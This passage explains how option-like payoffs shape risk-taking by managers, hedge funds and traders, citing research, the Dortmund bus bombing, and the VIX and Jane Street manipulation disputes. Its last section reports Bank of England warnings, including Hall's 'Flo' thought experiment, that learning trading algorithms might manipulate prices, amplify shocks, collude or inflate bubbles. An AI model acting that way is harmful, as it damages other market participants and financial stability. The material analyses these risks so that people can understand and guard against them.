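She also has 100 in other wealth and logarithmic utility, so she is indifferent between keeping everything she owns and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it. For her, an even chance of two amounts of total wealth is worth the square root of their product.

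| Options held | Wealth without the project | Wealth with the project | What the project is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 275 or 100 | 166 |
| 15 | 250 | 625 or 100 | 250 |
| 30 | 400 | 1,150 or 100 | 339 |

With 5 options she starts the project, and with 30 she refuses it. The options are just as convex in both cases, but with 30 she has much more to lose. If the firm had paid her in ordinary shares, she would refuse however many she held, because the project doesn't raise the average share price.

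In a 2004 paper, the financial economist Stephen Ross separated three effects of options on a manager's willingness to take risk. The convexity effect makes her more willing because the option limits her losses. The magnification effect makes her less willing because options tie more of her wealth to the share price. The translation effect arises because pay moves her to a different level of wealth, where she may feel differently about risk. If the chief executive with 30 options had 300 of other wealth instead of 100, doing nothing would leave her with 600 and taking the project would be worth 636 to her, so she would now take it.

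All three effects appear in one formula. Let f(x) be the manager's wealth when the firm is worth x, and let A(w) be her risk aversion at wealth w, defined as −u″(w)/u′(w) for a utility function u. Wherever f is smooth and rising, her aversion to swings in the firm's value is

A(f(x)) · f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x)

The last term, the convexity effect, lowers her risk aversion. The slope f′(x) magnifies her aversion A, which is measured at the wealth her pay has brought her to. Ross proved that no pay schedule makes every such manager, whatever her utility function, more willing to take risk.

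### A manager who can adjust her risk

The chief executive in the example makes a single choice, but a fund manager can change her investments every day. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, worked out what a risk-averse manager should do in that position. The manager receives a fixed sum plus an option that pays a fraction of any amount by which the assets' value exceeds a benchmark on a fixed date. She can't sell the option or hedge it with her own money. According to NYU Stern's lecture slides on the model, *Managerial Risk Incentives*, if she could hedge, she would in effect sell the option and then make the assets as volatile as possible to raise its price, so no finite level of volatility would be best.

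Suppose a manager with logarithmic utility has 2 of other wealth and will receive 20% of the fund's final value above 100, and nothing if the fund ends at or below 100. If the fund is worth 130 shortly before the final date and she stops investing, she ends with 8. If she makes a fair bet that leaves the fund at either 172 or zero, she has about a 76% chance of ending with 16.4 and otherwise ends with 2. She values that bet as much as a certain wealth of about 9.8, so she prefers it to stopping.

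The same reasoning applies to every fund value between zero and about 172, so the manager arranges never to finish in that range. More generally, Carpenter shows that such a manager finishes either well above the benchmark, with a valuable option, or far below it, with a worthless one. The fraction of the fund she puts into risky assets grows without limit when the fund is close to losing everything.

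After good results she becomes cautious. If the fund stands at 180 just before the final date, her wealth is 18. A 10% fall in the fund would cost her 3.6, or 20% of her wealth. Because the option doubles her exposure, she puts half as large a fraction of the fund in risky assets as she would of her own money. If she is given more options, she reduces the fund's volatility further.

So the same contract can lead a manager to gamble or to invest unusually cautiously, depending on how the fund has done, and the contract's convexity alone is not enough to predict which.

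### Why a long horizon restrains a fund manager

The manager in Carpenter's model is cautious partly because she is risk-averse. A manager who cares only about average pay can also limit her risk if she expects to keep her job.

Drechsler (2014) writes in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks* that most hedge funds pay their managers under a high-water mark contract. The manager earns a fee only when the fund exceeds its previous high. If a fund rises from 100 to 120, falls to 90 and climbs back to 120, she earns a fee on the first rise but nothing on the recovery. Over a single year, this contract works like a call option with the high-water mark as its strike price.

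Suppose a manager receives 20% of new gains on a fund of 100. Investors withdraw each year's gains, so the fund starts every year at 100 unless it has collapsed. If she invests safely, the fund gains 10 and she earns 2. If she gambles, the fund has equal chances of gaining 120 and losing everything. Both choices gain the fund 10 on average, but the gamble earns her 24 or nothing, an average of 12.

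In her last year, she gambles. Earlier on, the gamble also puts her future fees at risk. It earns her 10 more on average this year, but gives her a one-in-two chance of losing all later fees, so she should gamble only if those later fees are worth less than 20. If she doesn't discount the future, we can work backwards from the end:

- With one year left, she gambles and expects 12.
- With two years left, her future fees are worth 12, so she gambles and expects 18.
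- With three years left, her future fees are worth 18, so she gambles and expects 21.
- With four years left, her future fees are worth 21, so she invests safely.

She therefore invests safely until three years remain and then gambles every year until the fund collapses or her contract ends. If the contract has no end date, she invests safely if her yearly discount factor for later fees is above about 0.91 and gambles if it is lower.

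Panageas and Westerfield (2009) proved in *High-water marks* that even a risk-neutral manager, who cares only about average pay, puts a constant fraction of the fund into risky assets if she can adjust her investments continuously and her contract has no fixed end. They concluded that convex pay leads to risk-seeking only when the horizon is finite.

The proof depends on how much a fund below its high-water mark is worth to its manager. Suppose the fund has fallen to half the mark. Betting everything on double or nothing would bring it back to the mark half the time. If investments earn more than the interest rate on average, patient investing gives better odds of recovery but takes longer. To a manager who can wait, a fund at half the mark is therefore worth more than half as much as one at the mark. Her future fees are proportional to (W/H)^η, where W is the fund's value and H is the high-water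 mark. Because η is below 1, this function is concave in W, and she acts as if she were risk-averse.

The formulas in NYU Stern's slides show how much this restrains her. With no management fee, and no dismissal for losses,

η = β / (β + ω)

Here β is the yearly rate at which future fees lose value to her (through impatience, withdrawals and the chance that the fund closes) minus the interest rate. ω is half the square of the ratio of the risky asset's average return above the interest rate to its volatility. If the asset earns 4 percentage points more than the interest rate and has a volatility of 20%, ω is 0.02, and her best holding of risky assets is 1 + 50β times the value of the fund.

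| β | Risky assets as a multiple of the fund |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 26 |
| 1 | 51 |

Real investors would find all of these holdings alarming. Panageas and Westerfield showed that a long horizon keeps the manager's risk finite, but not necessarily low. She takes more risk the faster future fees lose value, and there is no upper limit to that risk as β grows.

Other agents with a convex reward in each period may also avoid gambling if they value later rewards and a bad result would reduce them. Even a patient agent may gamble if it starts afresh after every loss, because the loss doesn't reduce its later rewards. An agent near the end of its horizon may gamble because it has few rewards left to lose. The same reasoning would apply to a trading algorithm that plans ahead.

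A long horizon discourages an agent from gambling with its own future, but it can also encourage the agent to create disorder now for a later gain, as in the earlier example of a disruptive action.

### When fund managers gamble after losses

In Panageas and Westerfield's model, the manager keeps the same proportion of the fund in risky assets whether it is near its high-water mark or far below it. In Drechsler's version, investors can close the fund if it falls too far below the mark, and the manager must then take whatever other work she can find. She cuts risk after losses to save her job if her alternatives are poor, investors are strict or management fees are high. Otherwise, she takes more risk after losses. Being able to quit also makes her take more risk.

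Lan, Wang and Yang's *The Economics of Hedge Funds* (2013) likewise found that a risk-neutral manager cuts borrowing after losses to keep the fund open. But theorists disagree about how risk-taking is affected by management fees, which the manager collects whether or not the fund makes gains. In Drechsler's model, high fees can lead her to take less risk after losses because she would forfeit them if the fund closed. *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure* concludes that high fees increase risk-taking because they insure her income against bad years. Both effects seem plausible.

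The evidence on hedge funds is mixed. *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds* found that managers gamble when their funds have fallen to low values. According to the paper, a model covering several years can still predict such gambling, although it doesn't predict the sharp changes in risk near the high-water mark that a one-year model does.

### Evidence from nearly random option grants

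Comparing firms that grant many options with firms that grant few is not enough to show whether options change what chief executives do. A board may grant more options when the firm has good risky projects, and such a firm might have taken more risk anyway.

Shue and Townsend avoided this problem by using a quirk in how boards set pay. They studied chief executives of S&P 1500 firms from 1992 to 2010, many of whom received options under plans lasting about two years. Some plans fixed the dollar value of each year's grant. When such a plan ended, the next usually started at a higher value, so grants jumped on a schedule that had little to do with the firm's current prospects. Shue and Townsend predicted the timing of each jump from the length of the executive's previous plan, so that early renegotiations would not distort the result. In the predicted years, the value of new grants rose by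 about 15% more than in other years.

Other plans fixed the number of options, so the grant became more valuable when the share price rose. In Shue and Townsend's example, a grant of 28,128 options is worth $1 million in the first year. If the share price then rises by 20%, a new grant of the same size is worth $1.2 million, whereas a fixed-value plan would grant only 23,440 options. They compared how executives on the two kinds of plan responded to share-price movements across their industry, which no single executive controls.

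Both methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the firm's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. Volatility didn't rise significantly when a new plan began with a grant no larger than the last, so it's unlikely that something else about the start of a plan caused the increase. Adjusting for changes in total pay barely changed the results, so the executives probably weren't taking more risk just because they had become richer.

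The effect was three to five times larger for executives whose new options made up a large part of their option holdings than for those who already held many. Ross's magnification effect would produce this pattern, as in the example where the chief executive with 30 options turned down the project. Billings and colleagues (2019), in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?*, found a similar pattern in research spending, which rose with the convexity of pay at low and moderate levels, but by less and less as convexity increased.

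### Evidence from the 2005 accounting change

Before 2005, American firms could record an option's cost as the difference between the share price and the strike price on the day they granted it. They usually set the two equal, so the recorded cost was usually zero. In 2005, an accounting rule called FAS 123R began requiring firms to record the option's full estimated value. The rule made options look more expensive without changing their effect on managers, so it offered a natural test of what happens when firms remove convexity from managers' pay.

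In *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) found that options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points. The firms that would have faced the largest accounting charges cut options most. Firms replaced them with bonuses, restricted shares and long-term awards, so managers' pay became less convex but depended about as much as before on the share price. But Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that firms became less risky or invested and borrowed more cautiously.

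This looks like a serious problem for the idea that convex pay makes managers take risks. If pay stays equally sensitive to the share price but becomes less convex, Ross's magnification effect should hardly change, and the weaker convexity effect should lead managers to take less risk. In principle, the accounting change is a cleaner test of convexity than the larger grants Shue and Townsend studied, which raised both convexity and sensitivity and so could have increased or reduced risk-taking.

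The rule may not have removed as much convexity as it seemed to. Many firms replaced options with shares that executives received only if the firm met a performance target. These awards pay nothing below the target and more as results improve, much like an option. By 2008 nearly 40% of share-based awards had such conditions, and Shue and Townsend point out that the standard pay database doesn't contain enough detail to measure their convexity. They add that the rule applied to every firm at once, which makes it hard to know how risk would have changed without it.

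### Later studies of the accounting change

Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang (2023), in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, also studied the accounting change, but with a different measure of risk. Because share prices move for many reasons beyond a manager's control, the researchers estimated how risky each firm's mix of business lines was, as Aretz and colleagues had done in their hurricane study. For lack of unaffected firms, they compared firms that had relied heavily on options with firms that had used them less.

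Firms in the first group reduced the estimated risk of their business by about 8% relative to the others. They closed riskier lines and opened safer ones with worse growth prospects. They didn't significantly change how much they spent on acquisitions, research or equipment, which may be why studies of total investment had missed the shift. By contrast, the moderately distressed firms closed safe and valuable lines after hurricanes.

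Evidence from oil and gas producers supports the same conclusion. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk* (Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues, 2016) uses hand-collected data on these firms' hedging positions from 2003 to 2007. Firms that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more after the rule changed. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) studies firms after an unexpected rise in the risk of very bad outcomes, and also finds that convexity from options can encourage risk-taking.

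The average chief executive probably takes more risk when given moderately more options. Judging by the later studies, Hayes and colleagues probably missed a real change. The comparison by Carline and colleagues also has a weakness, because firms that relied on options may have differed from other firms in ways that affected their risk after 2005. None of these studies shows that a very large grant would have the same effect as a moderate one, and Ross and Carpenter give good reasons to think it might not.

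### Risk to the firm and to everyone else

In Shue and Townsend's study, nearly half of the increase in volatility came from extra borrowing. Borrowing makes a firm's shares more volatile even if its business stays the same. The effect on investment was small and not statistically significant.

Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012), in *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value*, found that convex pay led executives to take more market-wide risk but not more risk specific to their own firm. An executive can offset market-wide risk by trading the market in her own account, so she has less reason to avoid it. Taking more of this risk makes her firm's value rise and fall more with the market, but it doesn't necessarily make the market itself more volatile.

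Some evidence links executives' options to harm to other people. The American Accounting Association's *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* summarises a study of 1,916 American firms between 2000 and 2018. Firms had 6.7% more workplace violations, such as breaches of labour and safety law, when the sensitivity of their chief executives' options to volatility was one standard deviation higher. This is a correlation, and the study links the violations to cost-cutting, such as spending less on safety and increasing workloads. An executive who cuts the safety budget may cause accidents, but these are a side effect of what raises her pay and don't raise it themselves.

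Hedge funds could also add to disorder by becoming more cautious. Drechsler points out that they supply liquidity, standing ready to buy when others need to sell, and that their willingness to bear risk matters most in a crisis. If losses lead many managers to protect themselves by cutting risk at once, they may sell into a falling market and make prices more volatile.

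## Option holders who can move the price

Indebted shareholders and managers with options mostly change the risk of their own firm or fund. But an option's payoff depends on a market price that many other people rely on, and some option holders can move that price. They may damage the underlying company or trade heavily enough to move the price.

### The attack on Borussia Dortmund's bus

On 11 April 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club, as it left for a Champions League match. They shattered several windows, fractured the wrist of the defender Marc Bartra and damaged a police officer's hearing. Ten days later, police arrested Sergej W., a trained electrician. Prosecutors said he had bought put options on the club's shares on the day of the attack, according to DW's *Dortmund's Tuchel hails arrest of bomb attack suspect*.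 They alleged he then set off the bombs by remote control from a hotel room overlooking the route.

Prosecutors valued the Dortmund team-bus bomber's put options and other contracts at about €26,000 and said he had hoped to gain half a million, about 19 times his stake, according to The Local's *Dortmund team-bus bomber given 14-year jail sentence*. He allegedly took out a loan to place the bet, according to theScore's *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber given 14-year jail sentence*.

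At his trial he admitted setting off the bombs but said he had wanted to make money, not to hurt anyone. Prosecutors said he had meant to kill as many players as possible, and a physics expert testified that a layman can't control the force of such bombs. In November 2018 the court found him guilty of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to World Soccer Talk's *German sentenced to 14 years for Dortmund football team bus bomb* (2018).

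W. caused a disaster to profit from put options, which paid only if the club's shares fell, so his case is a less clear example of creating disorder for profit than it looks. He would have had the same motive if he had sold the shares short, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. A short seller gains nothing from volatility itself. Someone betting on volatility would also have gained if the club had won the Champions League and its shares had risen sharply.

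Puts can return many times what they cost, so W. could hope to make a fortune from a small loan. But any investor can buy puts on a company. The incentive to harm the company usually leads to nothing because people care about other things more, but W. was willing to kill for the money.

### Large bets on small markets

A trader can also move a price by buying or selling. She usually loses money if this is all she does, because she pushes the price up as she buys and down as she sells. She can profit if she also holds a larger position whose value depends on the same price. Zhang (2019) studies this problem in cash-settled contracts, which pay out according to a benchmark, an official price computed from trades in an underlying asset. Such benchmarks exist for oil, gas, gold, cattle, shares, interest rates and currencies.

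Suppose a trader holds contracts that earn her $1,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises. The underlying asset trades at $50, and every 100 units she buys raise its price by $1. Just before the exchange records the benchmark, she buys 100 units at an average price of $50.50, which takes the price to $51. Her contracts gain $1,000. If the price then drops back to $50 and she sells the units at that price, she loses $50 on them. If her contracts had earned only $25 per dollar, the same trades would have left her with a net loss of $25.

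Manipulating the benchmark works best when the contracts trade in a much bigger market than the asset does, because a trader can then build a large position in the contracts without moving their price, and move the benchmark with a fairly small purchase of the asset. This doesn't require a convex payoff, since these contracts earn the same amount for each dollar the benchmark rises. Whoever sold her the contracts has a motive to push the benchmark down.

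### The dispute over the VIX

The VIX measures how volatile traders expect American shares to be over the coming month. The exchange operator Cboe computes it from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index, which cost more when traders expect bigger swings. Traders can bet on the VIX through futures, which pay out according to its value on a set day each month. That value comes from an auction, as Bloomberg View (2017) explains. Traders submit bids and offers for S&P 500 options, and the prices at which they match are used to calculate the VIX. Some of the options seldom trade, so a modest order might shift their prices and change the payoff of a much larger position in VIX futures.

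Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in S&P 500 options jumps at VIX settlement, but only in the out-of-the-money options used to calculate the VIX. An option is out of the money if it would pay nothing at the current price. The jump was larger for options with more influence on the VIX and for those with a discontinuous influence, meaning a small change could shift the result abruptly.

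Cboe denied that this pattern was a sign of manipulation. According to BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?*, Cboe's explanation was that some holders of expiring VIX futures still want to bet on volatility, so they replace the futures with options. This is plausible because the natural replacement for a VIX future is the set of options in the VIX formula, with more money in the options that have more weight. Honest traders would therefore buy the same options as a manipulator, at the same time.

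Griffin and Shams tested whether the spikes could come from hedging or from traders gathering when it is easy to trade. They compared puts with calls, examined how many option contracts were outstanding around the settlement, and looked at a similar European volatility contract with an entirely different settlement procedure. If traders were only replacing expiring bets, holders of the European contract should have needed to do the same. They concluded that the results were consistent with manipulation but not with the innocent explanations.

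A strange settlement value is weaker evidence than these tests. After one sharp December drop, Bill Speth of Cboe pointed out that the everyday VIX uses the midpoint between bid and ask prices, while the settlement value uses actual trades, many of which were at the bid. If buyers bid 1.00 for an option and sellers ask 1.20, the everyday VIX uses 1.10, but the settlement calculation uses 1.00 if the option sells at the bid. Many such sales would lower the settlement value even if nobody intended to lower it.

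The tests make manipulation plausible but don't prove it. Whether a buyer in the auction had a motive to raise the VIX depends on which VIX contracts that buyer held, and trading volume doesn't reveal this.

If Griffin and Shams are right, the manipulators raised the measure of expected volatility without making the stock market more volatile. The holder of a VIX future earns more when that measure is higher. She could try to frighten the whole market, which would be difficult and expensive, or she could buy a few little-traded options at the right moment. Buying the options raises her payoff just as well. It harms the people on the other side of her futures and anyone who relies on an accurate settlement value.

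### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

The second market dispute involves detailed records of one firm's trades. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating share indices. It barred the firm from Indian markets and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million) in what SEBI called unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) reported that Jane Street had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years.

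Most of the allegations concern Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. Options on it were heavily traded on the days they expired. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) contains the regulator's full findings, including a detailed account of one such day, 17 January 2024. Turnover in the options that day, converted into the value of shares that would carry the same risk, was 353 times the turnover in the bank shares themselves. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the biggest bank shares. Most option traders therefore took as given an index that was set in the comparatively small market for the shares.

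According to SEBI, Jane Street bought bank shares, and futures on them, worth 43.7 billion rupees between 9:15 and 11:47 that day. In most of the shares, it accounted for 15% to 25% of trading by value. Over the same hours, it bought puts and sold calls on the index, which added 321 billion rupees to its bet on a fall, 7.3 times the value of the shares and futures. It sold the shares and futures in the afternoon.

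The firm lost 616 million rupees on the shares and futures that day and made 7.35 billion on Bank Nifty options. According to SEBI, the firm's morning purchases held the index up, which made puts cheap and calls expensive, and its afternoon sales pushed the index down. SEBI argues that nobody would buy and sell so aggressively within a day to profit from the shares alone. It alleges the same pattern on 14 other days. Over the 15 days, the firm made 39.1 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options and lost 2.0 billion on the shares and futures.

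SEBI alleges that Jane Street used a simpler method on six other days, three involving Bank Nifty options and three, in May 2025, involving options on another index, the Nifty. According to SEBI, Jane Street held large positions in options that were about to expire, and traded heavily in the last hour to move the index's closing level, which determined how much the options paid. This method resembles the example of the trader and the benchmark.

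#### How strong is the case?

Hedging explains Jane Street's trades poorly, although the firm told SEBI in August 2024 that they served to "remove unwanted delta". Delta is the number of shares that an option position behaves like, so removing it means hedging. Buying shares offsets a bet on a fall, but the firm's purchases on the morning of 17 January offset less than a seventh of the bet it had just added. For about the first two hours of the afternoon sales, the bet on a fall was still growing, so selling shares increased the firm's exposure to the index.

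But some of SEBI's evidence is weaker than it looks. SEBI chose most of the days it studied closely from the 30 on which Jane Street had made the most from Bank Nifty options, so large profits on those days are unsurprising. On 17 January, share prices had already dropped sharply at the opening after a large bank's results disappointed investors, so a bet on a further fall might have made money without any trades to push prices down.

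SEBI also measured the firm's effect on prices by adding up the differences between the price of each of its trades and that of the trade before. By this measure, Jane Street's purchases of bank shares that morning pushed the index up by 49,048 points, and everyone else pushed it down by 49,194. The index had opened at about 46,574, so if these figures showed what would have happened without the firm, the index would have fallen below zero. The measure therefore can't show how far the firm moved the market, though it does show that the firm was repeatedly willing to pay more than the last price.

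Jane Street's main reply has a similar weakness. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that the bank shares had risen when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). But the shares might have risen further if the firm had not sold. Settling the question requires a good estimate of how prices would have moved without the firm's trades.

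Jane Street has denied manipulation since July 2025. In September 2026 it told the tribunal that earlier examinations by SEBI and the stock exchange had found no evidence of it, according to Kochuveedan (2026), *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*. Jane Street deposited the money and SEBI lifted the ban, but as of early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India.

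Jane Street is now seeking logs that show who was on the other side of its trades. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI called the amount of data "absurd" and accused the firm of trying to delay the investigation. The tribunal finished hearing this dispute on 21 October 2026 and reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI describes the case as still under investigation, so the accusation of manipulation remains unproven.

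#### A bet on direction

If SEBI is right about everything, Jane Street disturbed a price that more than a million people relied on and profited from it, but that wouldn't show that a convex payoff was the motive. If someone buys a put and sells a call, both with a strike price of 47,000, she gains 1,000 if the index ends at 46,000 and loses 1,000 if it ends at 48,000. Together the two options pay 47,000 minus the index, so their combined payoff is a straight line. To the extent that Jane Street's puts and calls matched in this way, it gained from a lower index and had no stake in how volatile the index was.

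The alleged scheme would probably have made the index more volatile anyway, since it involved pushing the index up in the morning and down in the afternoon. But the firm would have profited because it knew when the pushes would come and other traders did not. It would have gained much less from a swing of the same size whose timing it couldn't predict.

Smaller traders can also use this method in smaller markets. In September 2026 SEBI accused two related Indian companies of using alternating futures trades to distort the prices of less heavily traded shares and profit on options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

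### Why hedging an option calms the price

Many professional option traders don't want to bet on whether a share will rise or fall. They hedge by trading the share itself, so that when the price moves a little, gains on one holding offset losses on the other. A trader who hedges options she has bought is left with something close to a pure bet on volatility. If gaining from disorder led people to create it, she ought to be among the most likely to do so.

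Suppose she holds call options that gain $50 for each dollar the share price rises, when the price is $100. She sells 50 borrowed shares, so for a small move her gains on one side match her losses on the other. But because the payoff is convex, the options become more sensitive as the price rises. If her hedge needs 2 more shares for each extra dollar (traders call this rate gamma), she has to sell another 10 shares when the price reaches $105. If it returns to $100, she buys them back.

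She has sold 10 shares at 105 and bought them back at 100, a gain of 50. The option is back where it started, except that it has lost some value because it has less time left to run. If that loss is 30, she is 20 ahead. If the price had stayed at 100, she would have lost 30. A move to 110 and back would have gained her 200 before the option's loss of value, four times as much as the smaller swing.

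The trader who sold her the options, and who hedges as well, must do the opposite at each step:

| | Holder of the options | Seller of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises to 105 | Sells 10 shares | Buys 10 shares |
| Price returns to 100 | Buys 10 shares | Sells 10 shares |
| Gain from these trades | 50 | −50 |
| Effect on the price | Dampens the swing | Amplifies the swing |

An option's holder and its seller both affect volatility in ways they don't want. The holder gains from volatility, but she collects her profit by selling after a rise, which reduces it. The seller loses from volatility, but he buys after a rise, which adds to it, because he would lose even more if the price kept rising.

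She could try to amplify the swing by buying after rises and selling after falls, but buying 10 shares at 105 and selling them at 100 would cost her 50. If she traded enough to notice her own effect on the price, she would have a reason to hedge less often, because hedging would dampen the movements she was waiting for. She would then calm the price less, but that is still far from causing disorder.

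Investors with similar convex payoffs can dampen or amplify volatility, depending on how they obtain those payoffs. Instead of buying an option, an investor can imitate one by trading the share, buying more after the price rises and selling some after it falls. This gives her much the same payoff as an option holder, but her trades amplify the price movements, as the hedging seller's do.

### How large the effect is

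Every option has a buyer and a seller, so if everyone hedged in the same way, the effects on volatility would cancel. But market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell options all day, hedge much more than ordinary investors, for whom constant trading in the share would be too expensive. The effect of hedging on volatility therefore depends on whether market makers have, on balance, bought or sold options.

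Ni, Pearson and colleagues (2021), in *Does Option Trading Have a Pervasive Impact on Underlying Stock Prices?*, found that market makers' hedging affects both a share's volatility and the chance of a large move in its price. In an earlier draft, Pearson, Poteshman and White (2006) made a preliminary estimate of the size of this effect, using records of option positions on 2,308 American shares from 1990 to 2001. The average share moved up or down by 3.10% a day. When market makers' net gamma was one standard deviation higher, the next day's movement was smaller by about 0.37 percentage points, or about 12% of the average.

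This pattern could also appear even if hedging had no effect, because investors who know that trouble is coming may buy options from market makers, leaving the market makers as net sellers just before prices become volatile. To address this, Pearson and colleagues looked at changes in the market makers' net gamma that came only from movements in the share price. An option's gamma is greatest when the share price is near the strike price, so net gamma changes as the price moves toward or away from the strikes of options the market makers already hold. The positions were at least several days old, so nobody could have created them in response to more recent news. The estimate of 12% comes from these changes, so it is reasonably good evidence that hedging itself affects volatility.

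They also describe a model, due to Frey, in which hedging multiplies the share's ordinary volatility by

1 / (1 + ρSΓ)

where S is the share price, Γ is the hedgers' total gamma and ρ measures how strongly their trades move the price. If ρSΓ is 0.1, because hedgers have bought more options than they have sold, volatility falls by about 9%. If it is −0.1, volatility rises by about 11%. At −0.5 volatility doubles, and as the figure approaches −1 it grows without limit. In this model, then, hedging by sellers can do more harm than hedging by holders does good.

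In the 2006 draft, the market makers' average net gamma was positive, so their hedging calmed prices on a typical day. This may be why earlier researchers, once they used proper comparisons, found no overall change in a share's volatility when options on it began to trade. Hedging calms prices on some days and makes them more volatile on others, so studies of the average would largely miss its effect.

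*Gamma zero*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, reports more recent estimates by the data company OptionMetrics that American shares are most volatile when dealers' net gamma is close to zero. In Frey's model, they should be most volatile when net gamma is as far below zero as possible. The estimates are less direct than those of Pearson and colleagues, because OptionMetrics infers the dealers' positions from how many options change hands at each strike price. But if the pattern is real, something besides hedging must be driving volatility when net gamma is near zero.

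The effect is easiest to see when options expire. Research by Ni, Pearson and Poteshman, which the 2006 draft summarises, found that share prices tend to cluster at option strike prices on expiry dates. In an option's last days, a market maker who has bought and hedged it has to sell shares when the price is above the strike and buy when it is below. These trades pull the price toward the strike, where the option pays nothing.

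## Trading algorithms that learn to create price bubbles

A trading algorithm that learns from experience might learn to manipulate prices because doing so is profitable, even if nobody at the firm intended it. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, examined this possibility in *Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 speech at the University of Exeter. The committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole.

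Hall imagined two trading algorithms built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what an asset is worth and buys when the price is below that estimate. "Flo" tries to predict what other traders will buy or sell, and what might force them to. When supply and demand change suddenly, Val tends to do badly, but Flo can profit. Hall asked why Flo would not then try to make such changes larger or more likely. At the extreme, he suggested, Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and so have a reason to amplify any shock.

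### How Flo could profit from a shock

Suppose an asset worth 100 has fallen to 95 after bad news, and a fund's risk limit forces it to sell if the price reaches 92. Flo borrows some units and sells them, which pushes the price from 95 to 92 and brings in an average of 93.50 per unit. The fund's forced sales then push the price down to 85. Flo buys back the units it owes, which raises the price to 88 and costs an average of 86.50 per unit, for a profit of 7 per unit.

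Flo has influence here as well as exposure, because pushing the price down by only 3 sets off someone else's sales. On an ordinary day, with the price at 100, Flo would have to push it down by 8, even as investors like Val bought. This fits Hall's warning that Flo's incentive might stay hidden on normal days and appear only when a shock hits.

Hall called his analysis a thought experiment and said he saw nothing like it in markets at the time. The Bank's later statements are also warnings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) set out the whole committee's view and briefly included Hall's argument that models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. But its summary gave more emphasis to the risk that many firms' algorithms would take similar positions and react to a shock in the same way.

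Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar warning about trading agents that react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

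Similar algorithms can turn a fall in prices into a crash by all selling at once, but they don't gain from the crash and may all lose money. Flo would amplify a crash because it profits from crashes. Most of the Bank's warnings are about algorithms being similar, so they support the Flo argument less than the headlines suggest.

### Whether profitable speculation steadies prices

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that speculators can destabilise a price only if, on average, they buy when it is high and sell when it is low, which loses money. Profitable speculators buy low and sell high, which raises low prices and reduces high ones. If Friedman was right, Flo, which seeks profit, should learn to steady the market.

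Oliver Hart and David Kreps disputed this in 1986. Speculators buy when they think a price is likely to rise, and that may not be when it is low. Suppose grain costs 100, and news arrives of a one-in-five chance that a drought will raise the price to 130. Speculators buy grain and store it, which raises today's price to 103. If the drought comes, their stocks keep the price down to 127. If it doesn't, they sell what they stored and the price falls to 97.

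The speculators break even on average, and their purchases are sensible. But when the alarm is false, they alone cause the price to rise and fall. In this example speculation still steadies prices overall, because it makes the drought's effects less severe. Hart and Kreps showed that in some markets speculation makes prices more volatile overall.

A 1990 paper by J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann is closer to Hall's concern. It models a market with positive-feedback investors, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Suppose a share trades at $100 and speculators learn early that it is worth $110. For each dollar the price rises, positive-feedback investors will buy half a share in the next period. Other investors will sell one share for each dollar by which the price exceeds the share's value.

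If speculators raise the price by r today, followers buy r/2 shares tomorrow, and the price must then stand r/2 above the share's value to persuade other investors to sell that many. Tomorrow's price will therefore be 110 + r/2. The speculators keep buying until today's price matches it:

100 + r = 110 + r/2, so r = 20.

Good news worth 10 has raised the price by 20. The speculators can sell to the followers at 120 and profit when the price returns to 110. If followers bought 0.8 of a share for each dollar, the price would rise by 50. As that figure approaches 1, the rise grows without limit.

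Friedman's argument fails here because the speculators' own purchases change what other people want to buy. How much it fails depends on how many investors chase rising prices and how much money is available to trade against them. A learning algorithm can learn whether its profits rise when it pushes the price, even though it can't measure either quantity directly.

### Algorithms that inflate a bubble together

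The speculators in the 1990 model are too small to move the price individually, so none of them sets out to cause a bubble. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji modeled a market with a few speculators large enough to move the price, and used algorithms to play them. The market also contains positive-feedback investors, as well as arbitrageurs with limited capacity to trade against mispricing (Dou 2026, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*). The speculators know something about the asset's true value.

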